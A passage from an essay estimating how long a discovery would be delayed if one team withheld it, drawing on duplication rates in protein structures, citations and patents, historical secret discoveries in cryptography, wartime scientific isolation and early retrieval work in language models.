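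A common starting point can shorten the delay caused by losing the first team to finish. Suppose the four teams all begin when a new tool appears, and each needs between 18 and 30 months, with every time in that range equally likely. A team working alone still takes 24 months on average, as before. But the first of the four now finishes after 20.4 months on average and the second 2.4 months later, so removing the first team delays the discovery by an average of 2.4 months instead of 8. Removing a team chosen at random delays it by only 0.6 months on average.

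When work accumulates towards a result, the constant-rate model overestimates the delay from losing one team. It could also greatly underestimate the delay if the people most likely to find the result have already tried and failed, because the rate of discovery among those who remain is lower.

### Unequal teams, dependent teams and unequal techniques

Real teams differ in talent, money and computing power. Suppose the four teams in the first example still take 6 months together, but one team supplies half of their combined rate. Without that team the wait doubles to 12 months, an average loss of 6 months instead of 2. Without one of the three weaker teams the wait is 7.2 months, an average loss of 1.2. The strongest team also wins most often, so the average delay from losing the winner rises from 8 months to 9.6. Counting teams therefore understates the importance of the leader and overstates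 that of the others.

The historical lists suggest that such leaders exist. *Convergence* reports that scientists who were more eminent took part in more simultaneous discoveries, and that the physicist Lord Kelvin took part in 30. The chapter compares great discoverers to people who buy many lottery tickets, which fits Merton's view of genius.

Dependence between teams generally makes the true delay longer than the model's estimate. Suppose that 12% of techniques have an independent twin and another 12% have a copy that a historian mistakes for an independent twin. Counting the copies as twins would reduce the estimated delay from 24 months to about 11. Teams can also be dependent without copying one another. If ten teams share a mistaken belief about which approach will work, they may have little more chance of finding the technique than one or two teams would. The model also leaves out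 racing, where losing a rival slows the other teams down.

Techniques also differ from one another, which makes an average over many of them unreliable. Suppose the true mean delay is 3 months for half of all techniques and 60 months for the other half. With a three-month window, 63% of the first group and 5% of the second have visible twins, or 34% overall. Treating all techniques as alike gives an estimated mean delay of about 7 months, but the true mean is 31.5. Lengthening the long delays would barely change the share with twins, because techniques rarely have visible twins whether their rivals are five years behind or fifty.

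By those figures, if an observer starts with no idea which half a technique belongs to, an independent twin raises the probability that rivals were close from 50% to 93%. The absence of a twin lowers it only to 28%, because rivals who are three months behind on average still fail to finish within the window more than a third of the time.

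## How often discoveries are duplicated, measured by surveys, patents and citations

Several researchers have measured what share of discoveries have a second discoverer, using scientists' careers, a database of protein structures, the vocabulary of a small field and patent files. Their rates range from 0.02% to more than 5%, partly because the studies count different things over different lengths of time.

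### What scientists reported

The oldest of these rates comes from the sociologist Warren Hagstrom's survey of American scientists for *Competition in Science* (1974). According to Clancy, the survey covered 1,947 academics in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology in the spring of 1966. Sixty-three percent said a rival had scooped them at least once in their careers, and 16% said it had happened more than once. When Hagstrom asked how worried they were about their current research, 1.2% said somebody had already anticipated it.

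Clancy turns the last figure into a risk per project. If people are on average halfway through a project, and the risk is the same throughout, the chance that a rival scoops any given project is about 2.5%. This fits the much larger career figure, though only roughly, because a career contains many projects. A scientist with 40 projects and a 2.5% risk on each has a 64% chance of being scooped at least once and a 26% chance of being scooped at least twice. The second number is well above the 16% that Hagstrom found.

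The 1.2% is about 23 people. It excludes anyone who had dropped a project after a rival published, because that project was no longer current. Respondents also judged for themselves whether a rival's paper contained their discovery.

### A near-complete record from structural biology

Records kept for another purpose avoid some of these problems. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses the Protein Data Bank, an archive of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large biological molecules. Journals require scientists to upload a structure to the archive before publication, and it stays hidden until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. The archive also groups proteins by how similar their chains of amino acids are. This let Hill and Stein find cases in which a second team had uploaded the same or a very similar protein before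 the first team's structure became public.

In one such race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, uploaded its structure on 27 March 2013, and a team at Leiden University uploaded a nearly identical one on 3 April. The archive released the first in June and the second in August, so a historian with only the release dates would put the teams two months apart instead of a week. The Leiden team finished without access to the Irvine structure, and it had collected its data seven months before the Irvine team did.

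Hill and Stein counted 1,611 races that took place between 1999 and 2017. These involved 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%, including both winners and losers. A team's chance of losing a race between submission and publication was about 3%. Clancy, using a 2020 draft by Hill and Stein that counted 1,630 races, puts the rate of independent discovery at 2.9% of proteins.

The 822 structural biologists who answered a survey by Hill and Stein put the risk of being scooped at 27% on average, nine times the measured rate. This weakens Merton's argument that scientists would hardly care so much about priority unless they expected somebody else to make the same discovery. Structural biologists do expect it, but they are usually wrong about the final months of a project.

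The archive has two advantages over a list of publications. It contains finished structures that nobody published, and about 15% of the losing projects never became papers. The teams are also unusually likely to be independent, since four out of five surveyed biologists said they rarely or never share findings before a journal publishes them.

Its main weakness is that it counts only rivals who had already finished. Hill and Stein also looked at teams that had collected their data but had not uploaded a structure when a rival's came out. These teams took 1.4 years longer to get from data to upload than teams in the main sample. They added more structures or wrote more about what the protein does, and they were more likely to use the winner's structure to solve their own. We therefore can't tell from their upload dates when they would have finished without the rival.

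### New words and shared citations

Most fields have no such archive, so researchers look for traces of duplication in the papers. Painter and colleagues (2020) studied evolutionary medicine, which applies ideas about evolution to health and disease. As Clancy describes the study, they listed the technical words in the field's articles from 1991 to 2006 and looked for new ones in articles from 2007 to 2011. They found 3,488 new words that appeared again in a later year. Of these, 197 (5.6%) appeared in more than one paper in their first year.

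Clancy thinks this figure is too high, because one author may have used a new word in two papers, and suggests that 2% to 3% is plausible, though that is a guess. Most of the new words came from other fields, so two teams could have found the same word in the same article or talk. They could also have used it for different purposes, and within a year one team could have read the other's paper.

Michaël Bikard looked for pairs of papers that later authors repeatedly cite next to each other. He explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* that scientists allocate credit through citations, so adjacent citations can reveal papers that share credit for a discovery. He published 10,927 pairs with four measures of similarity: how often authors cite the two papers together, how alike their wording is, how many months separate them, and whether a journal printed them back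 to back. Users can decide how similar two papers must be to count as the same discovery.

The pairs on Bikard's list come from PubMed, a database of 29.3 million biomedical papers, and there are fewer than four pairs per 10,000 papers. But most of those papers could not have qualified. Clancy explains that each paper needs at least five citations, and that at least three papers citing both must be available in full. He doesn't know how many papers meet these conditions, but argues that the rate of pairs among eligible papers is well below 3% as long as at least 1 in 100 do. That threshold is a little too low, because if exactly 1 in 100 qualified, there would be 3.7 pairs per 100 eligible papers. If 1 in 10 qualified, there would be 0.37. Bikard's list is therefore good for comparing twins with each other, but not for estimating how common they are. It also leaves out any second discoverer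 whose paper attracted few citations or was never published.

### Patents

Until 2013, American law gave a patent to the first person to make an invention, even if somebody else had applied first. When two parties applied for essentially the same invention, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference to decide who had invented it first. Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 decisions from 1998 to 2014. Clancy compares these with about 6.3 million successful applications from about the same period. Even if every decision concerned a true duplicate, only 0.02% of applications had one. The figure omits everyone who gave up before applying and any duplicates the examiners missed.

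Clancy gets a much higher rate from rejected applications. Cotropia and Schwartz (2018) studied 1.4 million patents issued between 1999 and 2007 and found that examiners later cited about 14% of them when rejecting a new application for lack of novelty. Many such rejections don't end the application, since the applicant can narrow the claim and try again. In a separate set of applications, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) found that examiners rejected 56% for lack of novelty at some point, and that 32% never became patents. If all 32% failed for lack of novelty, then 57% of the applications rejected on that ground never became patents (32 ÷ 56). Taking 57% of 14% gives 8%, Clancy's upper estimate of the share of patented inventions that somebody reinvents within a decade.

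The figure is an upper limit only on duplicates that reach the patent office. Many inventors search the files, find an existing patent and stop, so the true rate of potential reinvention could be higher. It could also be lower, because some of the rejected applicants had probably copied the earlier patent. Clancy himself hesitates to put much weight on the figure.

Overlapping patents may also result from conversation. In *The determinants of parallel invention*, Kang and Bekkers (2022) studied engineers who developed mobile-phone standards through an organisation that published attendance lists for its meetings. In about 1 in 10,000 pairs of patent applications, an examiner had cited one as an obstacle to the other. The chance was 0.01 to 0.02 percentage points higher, or roughly two to three times as high, if inventors of both had attended the same preceding meeting. It would therefore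 be a mistake to treat every overlapping pair as two independent inventions, although the result does not prove that the engineers passed ideas to each other, since those at a meeting may already have been working on the same problem.

### From a rate to a waiting time

A person who abstains from publishing an idea wants to know whether somebody else will eventually find it. Clancy estimates this by supposing that an idea takes a year to develop and that others have a 2% to 3% chance of publishing it in that year. If the first person drops the idea and the chance stays the same every year, the probability that nobody has published it after 20 years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or 54% to 67%. If the 2% to 3% covers a two-year project instead, the range is 74% to 82%. On either assumption, a typical idea would more likely than not still be unpublished after 20 years.

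The result depends heavily on the period that the starting rate covers. A year or two is reasonable for Hagstrom's figure, which concerns whole projects. Hill and Stein's 3% is the risk between submission and publication, which takes two to six months. Hagstrom's 2.5% is therefore close to the protein figure partly by coincidence. A risk of 3% every four months is about 9% a year. If that risk continued for 20 years, the chance that nobody else solved the structure would be 16%.

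| Starting rate | Period it covers | Chance that nobody else finds the idea in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% to 3%, short research project | 1 year | 54% to 67% |
| 2% to 3%, longer research project | 2 years | 74% to 82% |
| 8%, reinvented patents | 10 years | 85% |
| 3%, finished protein structures | 2 to 6 months | 3% to 30% |

The last row probably makes protein structures look more replaceable than most are. A few popular proteins attract many teams and account for a large share of the races, while the yearly chance for an obscure protein may be close to zero. Teams that began after the same technical advance will also tend to finish at about the same time, which raises the rate just after the first success but not ten years later.

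Clancy acknowledges that the chance of someone finding a neglected idea may change over time. It may rise as related knowledge grows, or fall as researchers move on to other subjects. He also looks at periods when war and the Cold War kept scientists apart, which confirm that an idea can remain undiscovered long after it becomes possible to find.

### Ideas that look important in advance

The more serious problem with a single rate is that people search harder for some ideas than for others. Clancy describes further work on the protein archive in which Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a structure would receive, using only what scientists could have known before they started, such as how many papers already existed on the protein and whether it occurs in humans. More groups worked on the structures with higher predicted citations. The most popular group of similar proteins received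 almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

This is better evidence than counting citations afterwards, since having two discoverers might make a result better known. Those counts show the same pattern, though. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom found that heavily cited scientists had more often been scooped, and patent examiners cite valuable patents more often when they reject later applications.

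Crowding may also make researchers work faster. Hill and Stein report that competition to publish first leads structural biologists to rush and lowers the quality of their results. Without that pressure, a runner-up who finished two months behind a rival might have taken longer and produced a better structure.

Clancy concludes that science and technology have a lot of redundancy in their most important ideas but not in the details. If an important idea has a 10% chance of being scooped each year, the chance that nobody else finds it within 20 years is only 12%. Clancy assumes the 10% to show how much a higher rate would matter, and no study he cites measured it. There is good evidence that important work attracts more rivals, but it is uncertain how many more years of protection those rivals provide.

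He expects the most fragile ideas to be those that turn out to be important although few people thought so beforehand. Hardly anyone is looking for such an idea, so if one scientist gives up, it may be a long time before another tries. For a builder of AI tools who is considering abstaining, the likely effect on a technique's arrival is better judged by how promising it looked before anyone had made it work than by its later fame.

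Potter doubts that this kind of fragility is a large risk, because the rate of parallel work in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* was high even with such inventions included. But the overall rate, 105 of 190, could be the same even if nobody had duplicated the inventions that looked unimportant at first. If there were 40 of these, a 70% rate among the other 150 would still give a total of 105. His list also contains only inventions that somebody made, so it leaves out any important idea that everyone missed. A better test would be to calculate separate rates for inventions that looked unimportant at first and those that did not, though Potter thinks dividing the list this way would be very difficult.

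### Papers that replace the same predecessor

Two studies from 2025 search for duplicates among the most influential papers. To judge whether a paper has replaced an earlier one in later authors' citations, Li and colleagues sort the later papers into three groups: A papers cite the new work but none of its references, B papers cite both, and C papers cite only the references. The new work's score is

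(A − B) ÷ (A + B + C)

A score near 1 means that later authors cite the new work but not what came before it. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.88, and the most cited work in its reference list is an incorrect model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey. Li and colleagues selected 12,564 papers with at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2, and treated those that shared the same most-cited reference as multiple discoveries. Since breakthroughs often came in such groups, they concluded that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

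The rule can identify real simultaneous discoveries, such as Li and colleagues' example of Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who separately proved that no general procedure can decide whether a statement of formal logic is valid. However, the rule does not require two papers to have reached the same result. Li and colleagues show that a high-scoring paper and the reference it replaces share a field 62% of the time, compared with 1.5% by chance, but the fields are as broad as molecular biology, so sharing one is weak evidence of a shared discovery.

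The rule also doesn't test whether discoveries were independent. Another example from Li and colleagues pairs Watson and Crick with Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling, whose paper on DNA appeared in the same year. Watson and Crick had seen X-ray results from Franklin's laboratory before they finished their model, so the two teams did not work independently. Li and colleagues state in a caption that multiple discoveries "are not independent", but they base this on the statistical pattern of group sizes, not on evidence about who knew what. All the papers in a group also depend on the paper they replace, so without it they might all have appeared later.

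Li and colleagues conclude little about timing. They grant that funding, infrastructure and collaboration affect how and when breakthroughs happen, and a person deciding whether to abstain needs to know both.

The score also misses some of the clearest simultaneous discoveries. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) gives the example of the J/ψ particle, which two teams announced on the same day in November 1974. Their papers cited each other, so later papers that credited both teams counted as B papers, which are assumed to still need the older work. The mutual citations lowered one paper's score from 0.80 to −0.64 and the other's from 0.085 to −0.11. A search limited to scores above 0.2 would therefore miss the first paper only because the teams cited each other, and would miss the second even if they hadn't.

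Kim and colleagues instead trained a model on the whole citation network to give each paper two positions in an abstract space, one based on the earlier work it draws on and one based on the later work that uses it. Two papers with nearly the same second position have been useful to later scientists in similar ways. Among papers in American Physical Society journals, they looked for nearest neighbours published in the same year and found 18,417 candidate pairs.

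Kim and colleagues then checked the 80 candidate papers with more than 300 citations. In 34, the authors mentioned or cited an independent discovery of the same thing. In another 30, the same authors had spread one discovery over several papers. The remaining 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. They count the first two groups as successes, which gives 80%. Only the first group, 43% of the papers, is relevant to whether somebody else would have made the discovery, and even there the evidence of independence is the authors' own statement.

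If 43% of all the candidates were independent, nearly 5% of the papers in the collection would have an independent duplicate. But the 80 papers are not representative, because they are important work, which attracts more rivals. Estimating the rate for ordinary physics papers would require checking pairs of ordinary papers.

### Applying the rates to machine learning

These figures come mostly from the natural sciences and from patents. Li and colleagues cover journal articles in all fields but leave out conference proceedings, where machine-learning researchers publish much of their work. Two machine-learning papers were among the ten breakthroughs that scientists recommended most often in their survey. A 2003 paper on latent Dirichlet allocation, a method for finding the topics in a collection of documents, scores 0.43. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design that current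 language models are based on, scores 0.03, far too low to be included in their search for multiples.

Proteins are also easier to compare than techniques. Two teams that work out the structure of the same protein should arrive at the same shape, but teams that give a language model a search engine may differ in how they train it, what it searches and what it does with the results. Hill and Stein chose structural biology partly because its questions have one right answer, and they warn that other fields may work differently.

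Secrecy also affects how many duplicate discoveries are visible. Structural biologists usually learn of a rival's result when a journal publishes it, whereas machine-learning researchers often post papers online before peer review. Suppose that in both fields the remaining teams would need another 24 months on average to repeat a discovery. If they hear about it after four months, about 15% of discoveries will have a visible duplicate. If they hear after one month, only 4% will, even though the rivals are just as close.

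## What happened when discoveries were kept secret or scientists were cut off

Rivals usually stop working on a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it, so published simultaneous discoveries are little help in estimating how long those rivals would have needed. If the first team keeps its discovery secret, rivals go on working, and a historian who later learns both dates can measure how long they took. A similar comparison is possible when war or politics prevents two groups of scientists from reading each other's papers. Secrecy is also the closest historical match to abstention, since the discoverers had an idea and withheld it from the public.

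### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange encrypted messages first had to agree on a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes that requirement by giving the recipient two keys, a public one that anyone can use to encrypt a message and a private one that decrypts it.

James Ellis worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, in the 1960s, when the armed forces were finding secret keys hard to manage. Ellis recalled in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that everyone, including himself, thought secure communication without a secret key was impossible, so nobody had a reason to look for it. He changed his mind after finding a 1944 Bell Telephone report on a system in which the person receiving a call adds noise to the line. An eavesdropper hears the noise, but the receiver knows what it was and can subtract it. Ellis concluded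 that secrecy was possible without a secret key if the recipient took part in the encryption.

In January 1970 he circulated a proof that ordinary encrypted messages could work this way. The scheme uses three enormous lookup tables, which an eavesdropper may also have. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the result, x. The sender uses x and the message together to look up an entry, z, in the second table, and sends z back. The recipient then uses z and k together to find the original message in the third table. If the tables are large and random enough, an eavesdropper cannot work backwards from x to k, and without k cannot recover the message from z. But nobody could build tables of that size, and for more than three years nobody at GCHQ found a practical substitute.

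Clifford Cocks found a method for non-secret encryption within six weeks of joining GCHQ. In Chalkdust's *In conversation with Clifford Cocks*, he recalled that his mentor had described the problem in mathematical terms and that he worked out a solution overnight. He had studied number theory, and he didn't know how many colleagues had already failed. *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'* (Cocks, 1973), a memo dated 20 November, set out the method. The recipient multiplies two large primes and sends out the product. Anyone can encrypt with the product, but decrypting requires the primes, which would take far too long to recover from it.

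Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT later found essentially the same method, now known as RSA. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) gives a small example. The recipient multiplies the primes 17 and 31 to get 527, and publishes 527 with an exponent, 7. To send the number 2, the sender calculates 2⁷, divides by 527 and keeps the remainder, which is 128. The recipient uses the primes to calculate a private exponent, 343, chosen so that 7 × 343 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 16 × 30. Raising 128 to the power 343 and dividing by 527 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. Cocks used the product itself as the public exponent, a difference that Ellis called superficial.

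In January 1974, a third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, described another scheme in *Non-Secret Encryption Using a Finite Field* that needed three transmissions per message. He later devised a simpler way for two people to create a shared key. Each person raises the same public number to a secret power, keeps only the remainder as in RSA, and sends it to the other. Each then does the same to the number received, using their own secret power again. Both get the same key because the order of the powers does not matter.

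### The same ideas outside GCHQ

Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, was working on the problem by the autumn of 1974. In his scheme, one person sends another a million puzzles, each containing a key. The second person solves one puzzle and uses its key to encrypt a test message, from which the first person can work out which key to use. An eavesdropper has to solve about half a million puzzles to find that key. By Diffie's figures, the two users need a few minutes and the eavesdropper most of a year. Merkle's instructor could not understand the proposal, so Merkle dropped the course. He then failed to get the idea published.

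Whitfield Diffie, who worked with Martin Hellman at Stanford, had the general idea of public keys in May 1975. He started from wanting a digital signature, which anyone can check but only one person can produce, rather than from noise on a telephone line. He combined two existing techniques: the random challenge a radar sends to an approaching aircraft, and a way of storing passwords in a scrambled form that is hard to reverse. A year later, Hellman found the same key exchange as Williamson.

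According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman knew nothing of the secret British work. GCHQ had shared Cocks's idea with allied intelligence agencies, so it could have leaked, but Diffie's different starting point makes that unlikely. GCHQ did not make its claim public until 1997, and the early dates come from its own documents. Schneier wrote in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that experts believe the claim. According to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*, Diffie accepted that the British had invented the idea in parallel.

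Diffie had his idea five years and four months after Ellis's proof, though the gap was nearly five years if Merkle counts as the second discoverer. The idea reached the public later, when Diffie and Hellman circulated a paper in December 1975 and presented it at a large conference in June 1976, more than six years after the proof.

The delay was shorter for RSA. Diffie dates the MIT team's success to May 1977, but their report is dated 4 April, three years and four and a half months after Cocks's memo. The team started from Diffie and Hellman's work, so this gap does not show how long they would have needed without help. Rivest told Communications of the ACM that Diffie and Hellman's paper had stimulated the MIT research. Without it, the three might not have been looking for such a method. Merkle's work could have prompted them instead, but only if he had managed to publish it.

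The documents do not show any delay for the key exchange. Williamson wrote up his version on 10 August 1976, about three months after Hellman's discovery. By then Diffie and Hellman (1976) had submitted *New Directions in Cryptography*, which contains the method. Ellis recalled that Williamson had thought of it much earlier. If Williamson did so soon after his first memo in January 1974, the delay was a little over two years, but the only evidence for this is Ellis's memory.

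Earlier publication might not have led to earlier use. GCHQ decided that implementing Cocks's method would be too expensive, because it would have needed special hardware and still been very slow. The British had also missed some of what the open researchers found. Ellis does not mention digital signatures in his history, and he acknowledged that nobody in the secret agencies had anticipated another of Merkle's inventions, a public-key system based on the puzzle of packing a container exactly full.

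### Differential cryptanalysis at IBM

There was a much longer delay in the case of the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM developed and the American government adopted in 1977. DES encrypts 64 bits at a time in 16 rounds, using a 56-bit key. Each round mixes part of the key into the message and then replaces small groups of bits according to lookup tables.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to find the key by comparing messages. The attacker gets the machine to encrypt two messages, a and b, that differ in a known way. The cipher combines both with the same key bits, k, so the key cancels out of the comparison:

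(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

Here ⊕ compares two bit strings and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The lookup tables turn some input differences into particular output differences unusually often. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example in which a quarter of the input pairs produce the same output difference, compared with one in 16 if the pairs were spread evenly over all 16 possible differences. The attacker follows the most likely differences through the rounds and looks for pairs of encrypted messages that end with the predicted difference. The attacker can then use these pairs to work out parts of the key.

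Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, revealed that the IBM team knew the technique as early as 1974 and chose the tables to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency, the team kept quiet because the attack worked against many ciphers and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it were published.

Outside IBM, Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 to attack FEAL, a cipher from the Japanese company NTT. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began their work that year. In 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining it. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir soon followed with several papers. The delay was therefore about 14 years until the first open work and 16 until publication.

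Published papers show several researchers reaching the idea between 1988 and 1990. By 1988 they were so close to one another that losing one would probably have delayed the method only slightly. But if IBM had published in 1974, everyone could have had it 14 years sooner. A historian who knew only the published papers might conclude that rivals were never more than a year or two behind.

IBM's secret knowledge may also have slowed the rediscovery, because IBM had used it to strengthen DES against the attack. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, wrote that another cipher, FEAL, had prompted the first version of their attack. They could break an eight-round version of DES in two minutes on a personal computer, but breaking the full cipher required about 140 trillion chosen messages. If IBM had never discovered the technique, DES might have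 been weaker and others might have noticed the attack sooner.

| Idea | Found in secret | Found in the open | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret | Ellis, January 1970 | Merkle, autumn 1974; Diffie, May 1975 | About 5 years |
| RSA | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 4 months, with help from Diffie and Hellman |
| Key exchange | Williamson, between January 1974 and August 1976 | Hellman, May 1976 | Unknown, at most 2 years 4 months |
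| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Several researchers, 1988 to 1990 | 14 to 16 years |

These delays may be shorter than is typical for secret discoveries, because secret organisations rarely reveal a method before outsiders have found it. IBM's team disclosed what it knew only after Biham and Shamir had published, and Coppersmith refused to tell them whether their attack was the strongest on DES that his team had known. Ellis wrote that cryptographers normally disclose their secrets only once further secrecy would bring no benefit. The table therefore probably omits methods that outsiders have not yet rediscovered.

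### Scientists on opposite sides of a war

When politics separates two groups of scientists, the work of each gives some idea of what science would have been like without the other. The First World War separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its partners, and an Allied boycott prolonged the division after the war. According to Clancy, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and conferences with speakers from both sides largely stopped.

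In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied papers in 160 leading journals from 1900 to 1930. After World War I began in 1914, the share of scientists' citations going to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to research from their own country. Citations to the enemy side's prewar work did not fall disproportionately. Scientists were presumably unaware of the newer papers, because if they had been refusing to cite their enemies for political reasons, they would probably have stopped citing the older papers too.

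Iaria and colleagues compared the words in paper titles and found that the two sides' research became less similar, by half a standard deviation relative to papers from the same country. Clancy describes the gap as widening each year until the end of the war. The gap then stopped growing but never fully closed. This is good evidence that scientists take up different questions when they cannot read each other's work. If discoveries were simply in the air, both sides should have kept working on much the same things. But titles show only a paper's topic, so they cannot show which discoveries one side made and the other missed, or how long it took to catch up.

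The isolation also reduced scientists' output. Before the war, biochemists in the United States had relied on leading research from the other side, while American biologists had relied on American research. After 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% compared with the biologists'. Across all fields, scientists who had depended on the other side's best work produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific terms. The results held when Iaria and colleagues excluded chemists, who were the most involved in making weapons, and when they allowed for how severely the war affected each country. Withholding a discovery can therefore keep other scientists from building on it until somebody repeats it. The size of the effect can't be used to estimate the loss from one missing paper, though, because these scientists lost access to the research of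 several countries at once.

The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. Clancy discusses a 2012 study of this separation by the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran. Andrei Kolmogorov had been producing important results in probability since the 1930s, and trained a school of mathematicians in Moscow that included Vladimir Arnold. The United States had no equivalent, and Americans worked far less in these subfields than the size of their community would suggest. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know how to solve it. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems.

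For Diaconis's problem, 20 years is a minimum, because the Americans had still not solved it when the isolation ended. It is also a single story that a newspaper printed because it was striking. Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians cited Soviet papers much more after the Soviet Union collapsed, but that the number of mathematics papers and the citations they received changed little overall. Clancy suggests that the most important ideas may have crossed the Iron Curtain anyway, or that both sides may have discovered them independently. He proposes testing this by taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and counting how many had an American counterpart. This would measure how often particular results were rediscovered, which comparing topics cannot do.

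### Publishing patent applications sooner

The American patent office once generally kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which could take years. Since a change in the law in 2000, it has published most applications 18 months after filing. Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues (2020) found in *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* that earlier publication reduced duplication. Clancy reports that the number of later applications that conflicted with a pending one fell by 5% to 15%.

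So some inventors had been repeating work because they could not see that somebody else had already done it. The same may be true in some of the remaining 85% to 95% of conflicts, although Clancy writes that these cannot simply be cases of people inventing something they had no way of knowing about. An inventor who applies ten months after a rival still cannot read the rival's application, so the new law could not have prevented that conflict. The 5% to 15% is the effect of ending secrecy somewhat sooner, and the share of inventions that somebody would eventually repeat could be much larger or smaller.

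### When a leading scientist dies

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly. After the deaths, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by a lasting 5% to 8% on average. The co-authors evidently relied on these scientists for something they could not easily replace.

The effect on whole fields was different. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin examined the subfields in which 452 such scientists had worked. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in these subfields, but other researchers published about 8% more. Many of these researchers were newcomers who drew on different earlier work, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge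 a living leader.

A field can therefore do well without its leading scientist and still lose the discoveries the scientist would have made. The newcomers used different sources, so they probably made different discoveries, though counting papers and citations cannot confirm this. A scientist's death is also a far larger change than a decision not to publish one technique, because a researcher who withholds a technique can still train students, advise colleagues and discourage challengers.

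### Why the delays differ so much

The longest waits in these cases are several times as long as the shortest, partly because some goals looked impossible. Cocks recalled that some of his colleagues thought Ellis's idea was crazy and that there had to be a reason it couldn't work. Diffie and Hellman's paper explained what a public-key system should do, and the MIT team devised one only about half a year after reading it.

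Demand also matters. Few people outside governments worked on cryptography in the early 1970s, and computer networks were only beginning to create a wider need for it. If every pair of users needs its own secret key, a network of n users needs n(n − 1) ÷ 2 keys, which is 4,950 for 100 users and 499,500 for 1,000. Ellis faced the military's version of this problem years before most civilians faced theirs, so his lead may reflect who needed a solution as much as how hard it was to find.

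Some ideas require skills or materials that are slow to appear. Kolmogorov built up his school over four decades, and for differential cryptanalysis, researchers needed a cipher on which the attack was easier to notice. The number theory behind RSA, by contrast, was already well known, and one new recruit could apply it overnight.

Luck could also account for much of the variation. Suppose the rest of the world had a constant chance each year of finding Ellis's idea. If the average wait were 2.3 years, a wait of at least 5.3 years would happen about 10% of the time, as would a wait of 5.3 years or less if the average were 50 years. One observed delay is therefore consistent with a very wide range of averages, even before accounting for secret discoveries that nobody has repeated, which are missing from the record.

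Machine learning now has far more researchers than open cryptography had in 1970. If having ten times as many researchers made a discovery ten times as likely each month, the 64 months between Ellis and Diffie would shrink to about six on average. But additional researchers help only if they are searching for the technique and don't all share the same mistaken reason for thinking it won't work.

A researcher can also try a new prompt on an existing language model in minutes and at little cost, which makes it easier to find something by accident or to test an idea that most people would dismiss. But few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so only a handful may be able to discover a technique that requires it.

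Fast preprints could shorten delays by giving everyone the same starting materials within days. They could also lengthen some delays by drawing researchers towards the same popular questions. This possibility is suggested by the First World War, when scientists who were cut off from one another explored more varied topics. Rivals can get a hint from an AI company's product even if its method is secret, whereas people outside GCHQ had no hint of Ellis's proof.

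## Case histories of retrieval, browsing and tool use in language models

Independent discovery is easier to check in machine learning than for most inventions on the historical lists, because preprints are dated and cite earlier work. Between 2019 and early 2025, several groups of papers gave language models access first to fixed collections of text, and later to live search engines and other programs.

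### Learning to retrieve passages

In open-domain question answering, a program has to find the evidence as well as the answer. Before 2019, most systems used keyword search to pick some Wikipedia passages, and a separately trained reader then marked the words that answered the question. The search stage could not be trained to correct its errors, and it often missed passages that used different words from the question.

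*Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering* (Lee, Chang and Toutanova, June 2019) introduced ORQA, a Google system that learned both stages together from questions and answers alone. One neural network turns the question into a vector, or list of numbers, and another does the same for each of 13 million passages. A passage's relevance score is the inner product of its vector and the question's, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results.

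The task is difficult because nobody tells the system which passage holds the evidence, and an answer such as "seven" also appears in many irrelevant passages. Lee and colleagues therefore first trained the retriever on the inverse cloze task, which needs no questions. The retriever is given one sentence and has to pick the passage it came from. With this training, ORQA beat keyword search by 6 to 19 percentage points on the three datasets whose question writers did not already know the answer.

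A team from Stanford and Facebook arrived at a model that looks things up by a different route. In November 2019, Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, described kNN-LM, which stores each position in a text collection as a vector for the preceding words, together with the word that came next. To continue a text x, the model finds the stored positions most like the current one and mixes their next words with its ordinary prediction:

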